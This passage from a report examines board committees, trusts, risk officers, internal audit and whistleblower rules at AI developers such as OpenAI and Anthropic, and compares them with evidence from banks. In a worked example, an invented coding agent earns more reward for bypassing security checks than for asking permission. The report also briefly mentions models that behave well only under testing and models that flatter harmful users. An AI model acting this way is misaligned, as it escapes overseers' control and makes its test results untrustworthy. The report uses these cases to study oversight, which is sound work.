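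The public learns much less. The company must report every year on its progress towards the mission, but the Safety and Security Committee has no duty under the memorandum to publish its decisions or even reveal how often it has required changes. As Aprill said, it is hard to know how well such companies are governed when they must disclose so little. The committee may have delayed or altered several models without outsiders knowing, or it may never have used its powers.

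### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, describes a board of seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove four of them, and the company's seven co-founders effectively choose the other three.

The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Between them, they should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They hold a special share that carries no right to profits and generally lets them vote only on their four board seats.

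The founders' power comes from another special share, held by Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three remaining directors. The founders who are still involved decide by majority how to cast those votes, with one vote each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. While all seven remain, any four can outvote all the public shareholders combined. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, would need two more founders to form a majority.

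This insulates the company from investors. Shareholders would lose by 49.9% to 50.1% whether they thought Anthropic was spending too much on safety or too little. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts the arrangement with the recent listing of SpaceX, which concentrated power in Musk's hands alone.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the trustees thought he was about to start a reckless training run, they could speak to the four directors they elected, who form a majority of the board and could instruct management to stop. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, and the new majority could replace the chief executive. This power is real but slow to use, because finding four qualified people willing to join the board in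 the middle of a dispute could take weeks. By then the run might be well advanced or the model released.

The founders can block the trust on other matters. They have the decisive vote on shareholder proposals, and the trust cannot remove the three directors they elect. The trust holds four of the seven board seats, so it would lose its majority if it lost one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi warns that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the others.

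It is less clear whether the founders can overrule the trust itself. When Anthropic was still a private company, the blog AI Lab Watch complained that shareholders could apparently override, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The prospectus has made the structure much easier to examine, but thezvi still reads it as letting the founders overrule the trust if they have employees on their side. Employees other than the founders hold a special class of shares that carry votes only on limited matters, and their votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. Stokel-Walker, however, reports that changing the structure would be very difficult and would need substantial agreement from several parties.

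These descriptions are compatible, because the founders and the staff could be two of the parties who must agree. If so, the trust is well protected against outside investors but less so against the people who run the company, who would also be the ones proposing a risky training run. Employees might refuse to help the founders override the trust, but they work for the founders, and many presumably own shares.

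Much depends on who the trustees and directors are. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, called the selection of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders were involved in choosing the initial trustees, which might help preserve the company's mission but also raises doubts about the trustees' independence. The trust's current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. To thezvi, the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

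Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given directors appointed by its trust a majority on the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, agrees only with qualifications that the trust really elects a majority.

The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and former Trump White House official Chris Liddell, according to a Reuters report published by KSL about the filing. Narasimhan's experience running a drug company is relevant, because regulators expect drug companies to produce evidence of safety before they sell a product. But neither man is known for technical work on AI, so they will depend on staff or outside experts to explain what a reward signal does. The committee has no majority if its members disagree, and Narasimhan has another very large company to run.

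The committee's powers are the biggest unknown. The prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model, and Frazier did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board. Anthropic's board, like any board, can give management instructions. But unless the chief executive has to get a committee's approval before a release, the board could stop one only if it found out in time.

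**Controlled-company status.** Anthropic is a controlled company under the rules of Nasdaq, where its shares are listed, because the trust can elect most of its board. Controlled companies are exempt from the requirement to have a nominating and corporate governance committee made up only of independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior executive who also chairs the board, on that committee. The exemption is a side effect of a trust intended to keep the board independent of commercial pressure.

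The damage may be limited, since the trust can elect four directors on its own. But a nominating committee typically recommends members for the board's other committees too. If Anthropic's does, the company's president can influence who serves on the safety and risk committee, which oversees her work and her brother's.

Each Anthropic founder owned more than 240 million ordinary shares at the end of September 2026. Before the listing, Reuters reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, so the founders have a large stake in the share price even though they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. Anthropic warned investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities because of its public purpose. But press accounts of the prospectus mention no rule like OpenAI's, which excludes shareholders' interests from safety decisions. An Anthropic director may lawfully give weight to the cost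 of a delay.

Once most of the founders have left, their special share and the employees' shares will disappear. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms, so nobody could replace all the directors in one annual election. Large American companies have largely abandoned such staggered boards this century, because annual elections make directors more responsive to shareholders. Anthropic prefers a staggered board broadly because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders.

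### Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Microsoft

The other developers are less explicit about how their boards oversee AI. Neither Hindustan Times nor Mascellino, in their reports on the accord, names a committee that Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI has chosen for the fourth layer. The companies have audit or risk committees that could take on the work, but most were set up for accounting, privacy or legal compliance.

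In 2019, Meta, then called Facebook, settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The settlement required it to create an independent privacy committee on its board. An independent nominating committee chose the members, and removing one took a supermajority. The regulator imposed these rules by legal order to try to make the committee independent even though one man controlled the votes. The accord leaves the same problem open at Meta. At least in the passages that The Western Journal quotes, it uses the word "independent" but sets no rules for choosing or removing members.

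Shareholders are not an effective substitute at such a company. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. According to The Straits Times, it had for years resisted shareholder activists' attempts to raise the issue at annual meetings. Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat any proposal he opposed, and the settlement came after the alleged harm.

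xAI, now part of SpaceX, is in a similar position, because Musk signed the accord as an executive and also dominates the company whose directors would have to enforce it. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together long held slightly more than half of the votes. In 2025, Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance to settle a shareholder lawsuit about its record on competition law. That committee could also review AI training, but the lawsuit did not concern how Google rewards its models.

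Nvidia and Microsoft have no controlling shareholder, so no one person can vote out directors who oppose the chief executive. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, but it also trains models and made the same promise as the others. Microsoft made no promise under the accord, but in 2024 it described its environmental, social and public policy committee as responsible for overseeing responsible AI. Such a broad remit makes it likely that someone on the board will hear about AI, but leaves less time for detailed questions, such as how a grader scores an answer.

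### Comparing the powers

The table compares the accord's fourth layer with the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also promised to meet the accord, which sets a minimum, but Microsoft has not.

| | White House accord | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Each company designates a board committee | The foundation appoints all the company's directors, and the safety committee belongs to the foundation's board | The trust elects four of seven directors, and the founders' vote decides the other three |
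| Who can remove | No rule in the quoted text | The foundation can remove company directors, but its right is not exclusive | The trust can remove its own four directors |
| Independence | "Independent", with no definition in the quoted text | The committee's chair and at least one other foundation director stay off the company's board | Trustees have no financial interest, but the company's president sits on the nominating committee |
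| Access to information | Reports from control teams and from internal and external auditors | The chair observes all company board and committee meetings and receives the directors' information | No special right in press accounts of the prospectus |
| Power over training | Oversight of controls during training, with no stated power to stop a run | Approval right over safety practices in development, with no explicit power to stop a run | No explicit committee power reported |
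| Power over release | No power to stop a release in the quoted text | Can halt a release, even below the risk thresholds | Final say unclear |
| Public reporting | No requirement in the quoted text | Annual company report on the mission, with no duty on the committee to publish decisions | Ordinary filings of a listed company |

On paper, OpenAI's committee has more power than the others to stop a release. If testers warned two weeks before a launch that a new model flatters people who are planning to do something harmful, OpenAI's committee could halt the release that day. Anthropic's two-member committee might have to take the matter to the full board. At Meta, a committee could object and might well prevail, but its members would know that Zuckerberg could replace them.

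None of the three columns contains an explicit power to stop a training run or change a training objective, though OpenAI's approval right comes closest. If the same flattery had come from the weight given to an approval signal, the committee could block the finished model's release, but it might have no recognised right to reject the signal when engineers first proposed it. Blocking the release would still put pressure on the engineers to retrain the model.

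Management makes the first decision on whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses the model's risks, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the board committee has to reverse that decision. OpenAI's board had a clear legal right to dismiss Sam Altman when it did so in November 2023, but he returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

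### Could an outside body bind a developer?

All these committees consist of directors, and the company or its controlling shareholders have some say over most of them. A company could instead give binding power to an outside body, as Meta has tried for content on Facebook and Instagram. Its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, consists of people who don't work for Meta and gets its money through a trust that Meta funded. The board can overturn Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta has committed to obeying unless doing so would break the law.

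However, the decisions of Meta's Oversight Board are binding only on individual posts. Meta must respond to the board's recommendations on general policy but can reject them. A training objective is much more like a general policy than a single post, because it influences every answer a model gives. A similar body for AI would therefore need the binding power over general policy that Meta did not give its board.

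Such a body would also need a way to find cases. People usually know when their posts disappear and can appeal, but nobody outside a developer sees a new reward signal or knows that it will affect them. The body could let outsiders who have been harmed bring complaints. Hugging Face, for example, could have asked it to examine the training that preceded the July break-in and order changes before the next run. This would give outsiders a say that none of the board committees gives them, but only after somebody had been harmed.

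Mistakes would also be more serious. If the Oversight Board wrongly restores a post, Meta can usually tolerate the result. An outside body that wrongly stopped a training run could do a developer far more damage, and one that wrongly approved a run could expose other people to harm. Developers would probably agree to binding review only if the reviewers had considerable technical skill and worked quickly, and developers would want to define the scope themselves. If a developer could also withdraw whenever it disliked a ruling, the reviewers would have little more power than a committee whose members the chief executive can replace.

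## What do risk officers and internal auditors do, and how does bad news reach directors?

A committee that can halt a release still has to learn that something is wrong. Independent directors work part-time and get most of their information from executives, who may not volunteer doubts about their own projects. OpenAI's published accounts of the GPT-4o update, for example, give no sign that any director heard about the testers' doubts before the launch. Banks and other large companies try to solve this problem with risk officers, internal auditors and protected reporting channels.

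### Owners, challengers and auditors

Most listed companies use some version of the three lines model, according to Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, publishes the model, which gives three groups different jobs:

- The teams that build and sell a product own its risks. They decide what to do and answer for the results.
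- Risk specialists, such as security and compliance staff, help those teams and challenge their judgement. At a bank, many of them work for a chief risk officer, the executive who measures and challenges the risks that other executives take.
- Internal audit tests whether the product teams and the risk specialists are doing their jobs. It is a permanent unit inside the company, but it reports to the board, usually through the audit committee.

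A chief risk officer tells directors how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far they can trust that estimate. For example, the head of internal audit might report that the method behind it is flawed.

The invented coding agent from earlier shows how this could work for a training decision. Under its reward formula, bypassing a security check earned 0.74 and stopping to ask for permission earned 0.27. The agent team, which owns the risk, runs 1,000 trial tasks, finds 20 bypasses and proposes to start training. The risk specialists read the formula and object until the team raises the penalty for a bypass from 0.5 to 1.2. A bypass earns 1.24 before the penalty, so it now earns 1.24 − 1.2 = 0.04, less than the reward for asking. The chief risk officer then tells the board committee that the team has fixed the problem.

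Three months later, internal auditors check whether that is true. They plant 300 bypasses in the training logs, and the software that applies the penalty detects only 200. An agent that bypasses a check therefore loses 1.2 only two times in three, or 0.8 on average. Its average reward is 1.24 − 0.8 = 0.44, so bypassing still earns a higher reward than asking. The penalty works only if the software detects more than 0.97 ÷ 1.2, or about 81%, of bypasses. The auditors also sample 40 recent changes to reward formulas and find that 9 never reached the risk specialists, because engineers had labelled them as bug fixes. They report both findings to the board committee, which can ask the chief risk officer why nobody had tested the detector.

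The division of labour has its own risks. An engineer who knows that two other groups will check a formula may check it less carefully. Directors can also receive so many uncoordinated reports that they stop reading them closely, which Schuett calls "assurance fatigue". Meanwhile, each group may assume that another has covered a gap.

### The case for internal audit at AI developers

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that every frontier developer should have a permanent audit unit of this kind. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for a similar internal team that checks whether controls work.

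Much of his case concerns tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer may never test for some of these capabilities, so auditors could examine how staff choose their tests and find out what other developers look for. Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to what a model does in the real world. Auditors could try to predict later test results from early ones, which would show executives and directors how far to trust the tests. The people who build a model often test it themselves during training, and they have strong reasons to release it quickly. An auditor could attend their discussions and question convenient interpretations of the results. A model might also learn to behave well only during tests, and auditors with enough technical skill could test for this deception directly.

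Auditors would also check whether a company follows its safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Pausing a project is extremely expensive, so staff have an incentive to conclude that their safeguards are good enough. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company complies more than superficially.

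Auditors look for gaps like the one in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor could have found it by comparing a list of all tests in which models used tools with a list of the monitored ones, though management would still have had to act on the finding.

Schuett concedes that internal audit would slow developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors could have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay may be in a developer's own interest, because Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But this is weak evidence that markets protect outsiders, because investors reacted to a product that embarrassed the company and might not react at all to risks to other people.

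He also accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, so he wants outside auditors as well. Staffing would be difficult too, because few people understand both auditing and AI. When he wrote, nobody had developed a method for auditing a frontier developer, and any method could quickly become outdated.

Studies of other companies link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to invest in it. The findings also may not apply to AI training, since fraud is easier to define than a bad training objective. Auditors also need a standard to audit against. If the directors have never set a limit on harm to outsiders, they can't tell from a clean audit report whether the company is causing any.

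### How developers' safety frameworks scored

Schuett found little public sign that the leading developers had chief risk officers, board risk committees or internal audit units, though he noted that they might use other names for them. The nonprofit SaferAI assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published, and its report, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), gives more detailed evidence.

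SaferAI's researchers scored companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the matter and 100% if its commitment was exemplary. Vague promises, such as "we may consider", scored lower than firm ones. One researcher gave the initial governance scores, and two others reviewed them for consistency.

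The median company scored 20% for risk governance. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 75%. This gap of 55 percentage points was the widest of the four areas studied. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers could close much of it by borrowing practices from other industries, whereas some methods needed to measure AI risk may not exist yet.

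The table shows the overall governance score and five of its components, in per cent, for seven of the companies.

| | Governance overall | Executive risk officer | Challenge to management | Internal audit | Board risk committee | Speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 90 |
| G42 | 38 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 10 or less | 90 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 90 | 25 |
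| Microsoft | 25 | 25 | 10 or less | 50 | 10 or less | 75 |
| xAI | 16 | 0 | 10 or less | 10 | 10 or less | 75 |
| Meta | 15 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 10 or less | 10 or less |
| Google DeepMind | 12 | 0 | 10 or less | 10 | 10 or less | 10 or less |

OpenAI scored 90% for its board committee and 0% for a risk officer, while Anthropic scored well on the risk officer and badly on the committee. No company scored above 50% for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest because its framework falls under the company's general internal audit, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether those auditors would examine AI risks or only check procedures. Large listed companies such as Meta generally have internal auditors for their finances, so a score of zero means that the framework gives those auditors no part in AI risk.

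These scores measure what companies wrote, and their practice may be better or worse. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the safety documentation its framework had promised. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, so G42's second place for governance deserves some caution. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten.

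### Who approves what at Anthropic and OpenAI

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the catastrophic risks of Anthropic's models and explains whether the benefits justify them. It goes through four steps:

1. Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft.
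2. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and outside experts usually comment as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. They also make the final decision on any plans to develop or release models that depend on it.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

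The board and the trust therefore normally hear about a decision after management has made it. They must both approve the report in advance only if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a company's own models add little to a danger that other developers' models create anyway. Suppose Anthropic concluded that AI models across the industry had made biological attacks much more likely, but that withdrawing its own model would barely help because attackers could use a competitor's. Management would need both the board and the trust to approve the report before it could proceed on that argument.

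This exception gives directors a say when the danger to the public may be very high. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the comparison played a major role. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could sincerely conclude that Anthropic's own safeguards were sufficient, and so would not need approval. A director who disagreed could still ask the board to intervene, but the model might already be in use.

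Anthropic doesn't write a Risk Report for every release. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't list the same approval steps for this analysis or require Anthropic to send it to the board.

Directors do get some information that management hasn't summarised. The internal feedback could be especially useful, since it may contain objections from the staff who know the models best. Anthropic also has to give the complete report to at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice that it omits a known problem. Before July, Anthropic had to give it to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said it made the change because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

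Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders assesses risks and recommends safeguards, but management decides whether to accept the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards, then judges the remaining risk. Management can also decide without the group. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

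An advisory group can leave a record of its advice, so if it recommends a delay and management releases the model anyway, a board committee can compare the advice with the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together, and directors may never learn that they disagreed. OpenAI's committee could make use of such a record by requiring management to report every recommendation it rejects.

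However, the members of OpenAI's group are leaders of the company they advise, and the April 2025 framework did not name them, as *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out. Outsiders therefore could not tell from the framework how many members ran the products whose risks they were assessing.

### Could the risk officer say no?

Of the roles at the two companies, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest to a bank's chief risk officer. The role dates from the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, makes sure it gets enough resources, approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, and receives complaints that someone has broken the policy. The three lines model would divide these tasks among several people. Stelling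 and colleagues could not tell from the earlier version of the policy whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them.

The policy appears to require the officer's approval as well as the chief executive's, but it has no procedure for a disagreement between them. An officer who refused to approve a report would need some protection, but the policy has no rules on the officer's appointment, removal, pay or term of office.

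For comparison, a 2017 circular from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, required a bank's board to approve the chief risk officer's appointment for a fixed term. A bank could remove the officer early only with the board's approval, and had to inform the central bank and, if it was listed, the stock exchange. An officer who reported to the chief executive also had to meet the board's risk committee at least once a quarter without the chief executive present. The officer could not have business targets or a second job in the bank. Under separate guidance, banks were to set the pay of risk staff independently of the business units those staff oversee.

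Under rules like these, a chief executive who wanted to replace a stubborn risk officer the week before a launch would have to explain the decision to the board and then to a regulator. Nothing in Anthropic's policy would stop the chief executive from giving the job to somebody else immediately. Directors could ask to see the officer alone, but the policy does not guarantee this.

In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. An Indian bank could not have combined the two roles. A co-founder is harder to push aside than a hired risk officer and would understand a reward formula immediately. But Kaplan would also have been reviewing research he helped to lead, while holding a large stake in the company that stood to profit from it. The evidence from banks bears on whether formal independence makes risk officers more effective.

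Anthropic's policy does not mention an internal audit unit. The company regularly reviews its own compliance, and about once a year it pays an outside party to check whether it followed the main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. An internal review in 2024 found several lapses, which Anthropic published. One set of tests was three days late. More seriously, some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which can make it look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It may well be right, but an internal auditor who reported to the board could have given directors a second opinion.

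### Reporting past management

Employees can sometimes report a problem without going through their managers. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously. They can choose between at least two recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect people from retaliation. It promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

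The policy does not require that a director receive complaints about the chief executive. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that the reporting channel covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Anthropic had not published its policies on other misconduct. The Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks, so an engineer who thought a reward signal was making a model flatter vulnerable users would probably have to complain some other way. In March 2026, Anthropic published revised reporting rules, with more channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

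Other developers' promises vary widely. Microsoft's framework offers anonymity and protection from retaliation, and xAI's protects staff who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's framework refers to a whistleblower policy but contains no promise against retaliation. They scored only the framework, so they gave no credit for the separate policy on raising concerns that OpenAI published in 2024.

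California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, turned some of these promises into legal duties. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, even if the chief executive would prefer not to, but must leave out any officer or director accused in the report.

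The Californian law's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so the engineer who writes a reward formula may not qualify. The danger they report must also threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall well short of that. An employee could still report that the company had broken its published safety framework, because large developers have a legal duty to follow theirs. California's general whistleblower law also protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the authorities.

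Because Anthropic is now a listed company, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires its audit committee to accept anonymous complaints about accounting. The same act protects employees who report fraud against shareholders. It could help someone who knew that the company had lied to investors about its safety tests, but not someone whose only complaint was that the tests were inadequate.

European Union law covers more people, including contractors, former employees and job applicants, and lets them go to a public authority without first telling the company. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report violations of the act. A worker in the EU who objects to a training objective therefore has strong protection if the objective breaks a rule, but much less if it is harmful without breaking one.

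## Have risk committees and risk officers worked in other industries?

Chief risk officers and board risk committees are new to most AI developers, but many large banks have had them since the 1990s. Banks whose risk officers had more standing generally did better in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. American law later required banks to set up risk committees, but this did not measurably lower their risk. Investigations of Wells Fargo, Credit Suisse and Boeing help explain how a board can miss a serious danger that people lower in the company already know about.

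### Banks with powerful risk officers

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 of the largest listed American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Together they held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Each bank got a yearly score based on six facts:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
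- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year had lower tail risk in the next. An earlier version, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), used slightly different data and suggested a large effect, with tail risk falling by 0.62 of a standard deviation when a bank's score rose by one standard deviation.

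The link between the score and tail risk appeared only after Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted for size and other differences between banks. The simple correlation was weak enough to be chance. The score is also based on positions and pay, so it can't show whether a risk officer ever stopped a trade. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, up from 40% in 1994, so just having one can't explain why some banks came through the crisis better than others.

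Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked at whom the risk officer reports to. They had basic data on 372 American banks and detailed data on 85, whose shares lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjustment, returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks where the risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. Only seven banks had the first arrangement and six had the second, so a few unusual banks could have produced the whole result.

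Having a risk committee did not help by itself. In the detailed sample, a committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, and each meeting per year with returns 4.8 points higher. Taken literally, these estimates mean that a bank with a committee did better than one without only if the committee met more than six times a year, and the average was about four. The sample has too few banks for the exact number to be reliable, but a committee that rarely meets seems unlikely to restrain anyone.

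Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with more independent directors, or more directors with experience in banking and insurance, tended to do worse, which is awkward for reformers who want more such directors. The link was statistically significant in only some of the tests. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks that investors liked at the time. This fits the earlier point that a director can be independent of the chief executive and still want a higher share price.

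### Do careful banks simply choose stronger risk officers?

Suppose that risk officers have no effect. Half of 100 banks are cautious and have a 2% chance of a disastrous year, while the other half are aggressive and have a 10% chance. Cautious bankers like to hire powerful risk officers, so 40 of the 50 cautious banks have one, compared with 10 of the 50 aggressive banks. The average chance of disaster is then 3.6% at banks with a powerful officer and 8.4% at the rest. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that powerful officers more than halve the chance of disaster.

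The bias can also run in the opposite direction, making risk officers look less useful than they are. A bank that plans to trade risky products has more reason to hire a strong risk officer, just as people in dangerous jobs buy more insurance.

To address this problem, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time in some of their tests, which removes any permanent difference in caution. This doesn't account for changes in caution, because directors who have had a scare may cut risky lending and promote the risk officer in the same year. They ran further tests for this and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole result, but they admitted that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

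Their evidence from an earlier crisis supports the sceptics. Banks that suffered badly when Russia defaulted in 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks over the following decade, and did not strengthen them any faster. If banks chose their risk officers to suit the dangers they faced, the banks hit hardest should have strengthened their risk functions most. Some banks seem instead to have a lasting preference for risk and not to want a strong risk officer arguing with them.

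### When the law required a committee

A better test would be to require banks to have risk committees and risk officers whether or not the banks were cautious. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the crisis, came close to this. It required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. The officer reports to both the committee and the chief executive. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the committee must meet at least quarterly, keep full records and include a member with experience in managing risk.

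*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, found no evidence that a risk committee or a risk officer made a bank safer. The study compared banks just above the threshold for the legal requirement with banks just below it, which should otherwise be similar. It also compared how risk changed at different banks after the law passed.

That result comes from banks near the thresholds, so it may not hold for the largest ones. Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2023) also had too few banks around the $50 billion threshold to run one of their two tests on risk officers. An earlier version of the study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), found strong evidence that risk fell after the law passed, but the fall had nothing to do with the two requirements. Other parts of the law, or memories of the crisis, may have made all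 banks more careful.

The finding can be read in at least two ways. Banks may have filled the posts to satisfy regulators while the same people kept making the decisions. For example, Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that JPMorgan had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, offer a more favorable reading. They also found that setting up a committee doesn't reduce a bank's risk on average, but they argue that reducing risk was never its purpose. Many large banks had set one up voluntarily, and in their theory a good committee can be valuable to shareholders even if the bank takes just as much risk. Stulz and colleagues (2022) disclosed that one of them chaired a bank's board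 and that two others had done paid work in the industry.

A risk committee that works perfectly for shareholders will allow any risk that is profitable enough, including risks whose harm would fall on other people. It would reduce those risks only if somebody gave it a limit to enforce. *Risk governance* finds lower tail risk and better performance at banks whose boards adopted "risk appetite" practices, deciding in advance how much risk the bank would accept. But cautious boards may be more willing to set such limits, so the limits themselves may not explain the results. The studies from the crisis have the same weakness.

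### Wells Fargo's sales targets

For years, Wells Fargo set its branch staff ambitious targets for selling extra accounts and cards. Some staff met them by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. Regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined the bank $185 million in September 2016, and its independent directors commissioned an inquiry. The inquiry's report, Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), drew on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents.

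According to the report, an internal investigator recommended as early as 2004 that the bank reduce or end its sales goals. Nobody presented the problem to the board as a significant risk until 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* had written about it. Early in 2015, managers told directors that their remedies were working. A presentation to the board's risk committee that May gave directors the impression that the bank had dismissed about 230 people, when it had dismissed about 5,300 over five years. Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reports that the board says it learned the real figure only when the authorities announced the fine.

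Wells Fargo's directors could discuss the issue regularly and still misjudge it, because the person under scrutiny controlled the figures. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank, tried to stop colleagues from taking the matter higher and withheld the number of dismissals from the board, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself*. The bank had a risk committee and a chief risk officer, but it let its divisions run themselves, so central risk staff had little power over her. John Stumpf, the chief executive and board chair, was too slow to challenge her.

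The targets got less attention than the people who cheated to meet them. Some managers called the sales goals the "50/50 plan" because they expected only half the regions to reach them. The goals rewarded employees for opening accounts, which are easy to count, at the expense of checking whether customers wanted them, which is harder to measure. Dismissing thousands of people left their replacements with the same incentive.

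The directors who wrote the report were also describing their own conduct. One of the four, Enrique Hernandez, chaired the board's risk committee, according to a California State Assembly briefing. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), a critical piece on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called the report only nominally independent. The report gives specific and credible evidence that managers withheld figures. It is less persuasive on whether directors should have asked for the total in 2014, when newspapers had already reported a problem.

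### Credit Suisse and Archegos

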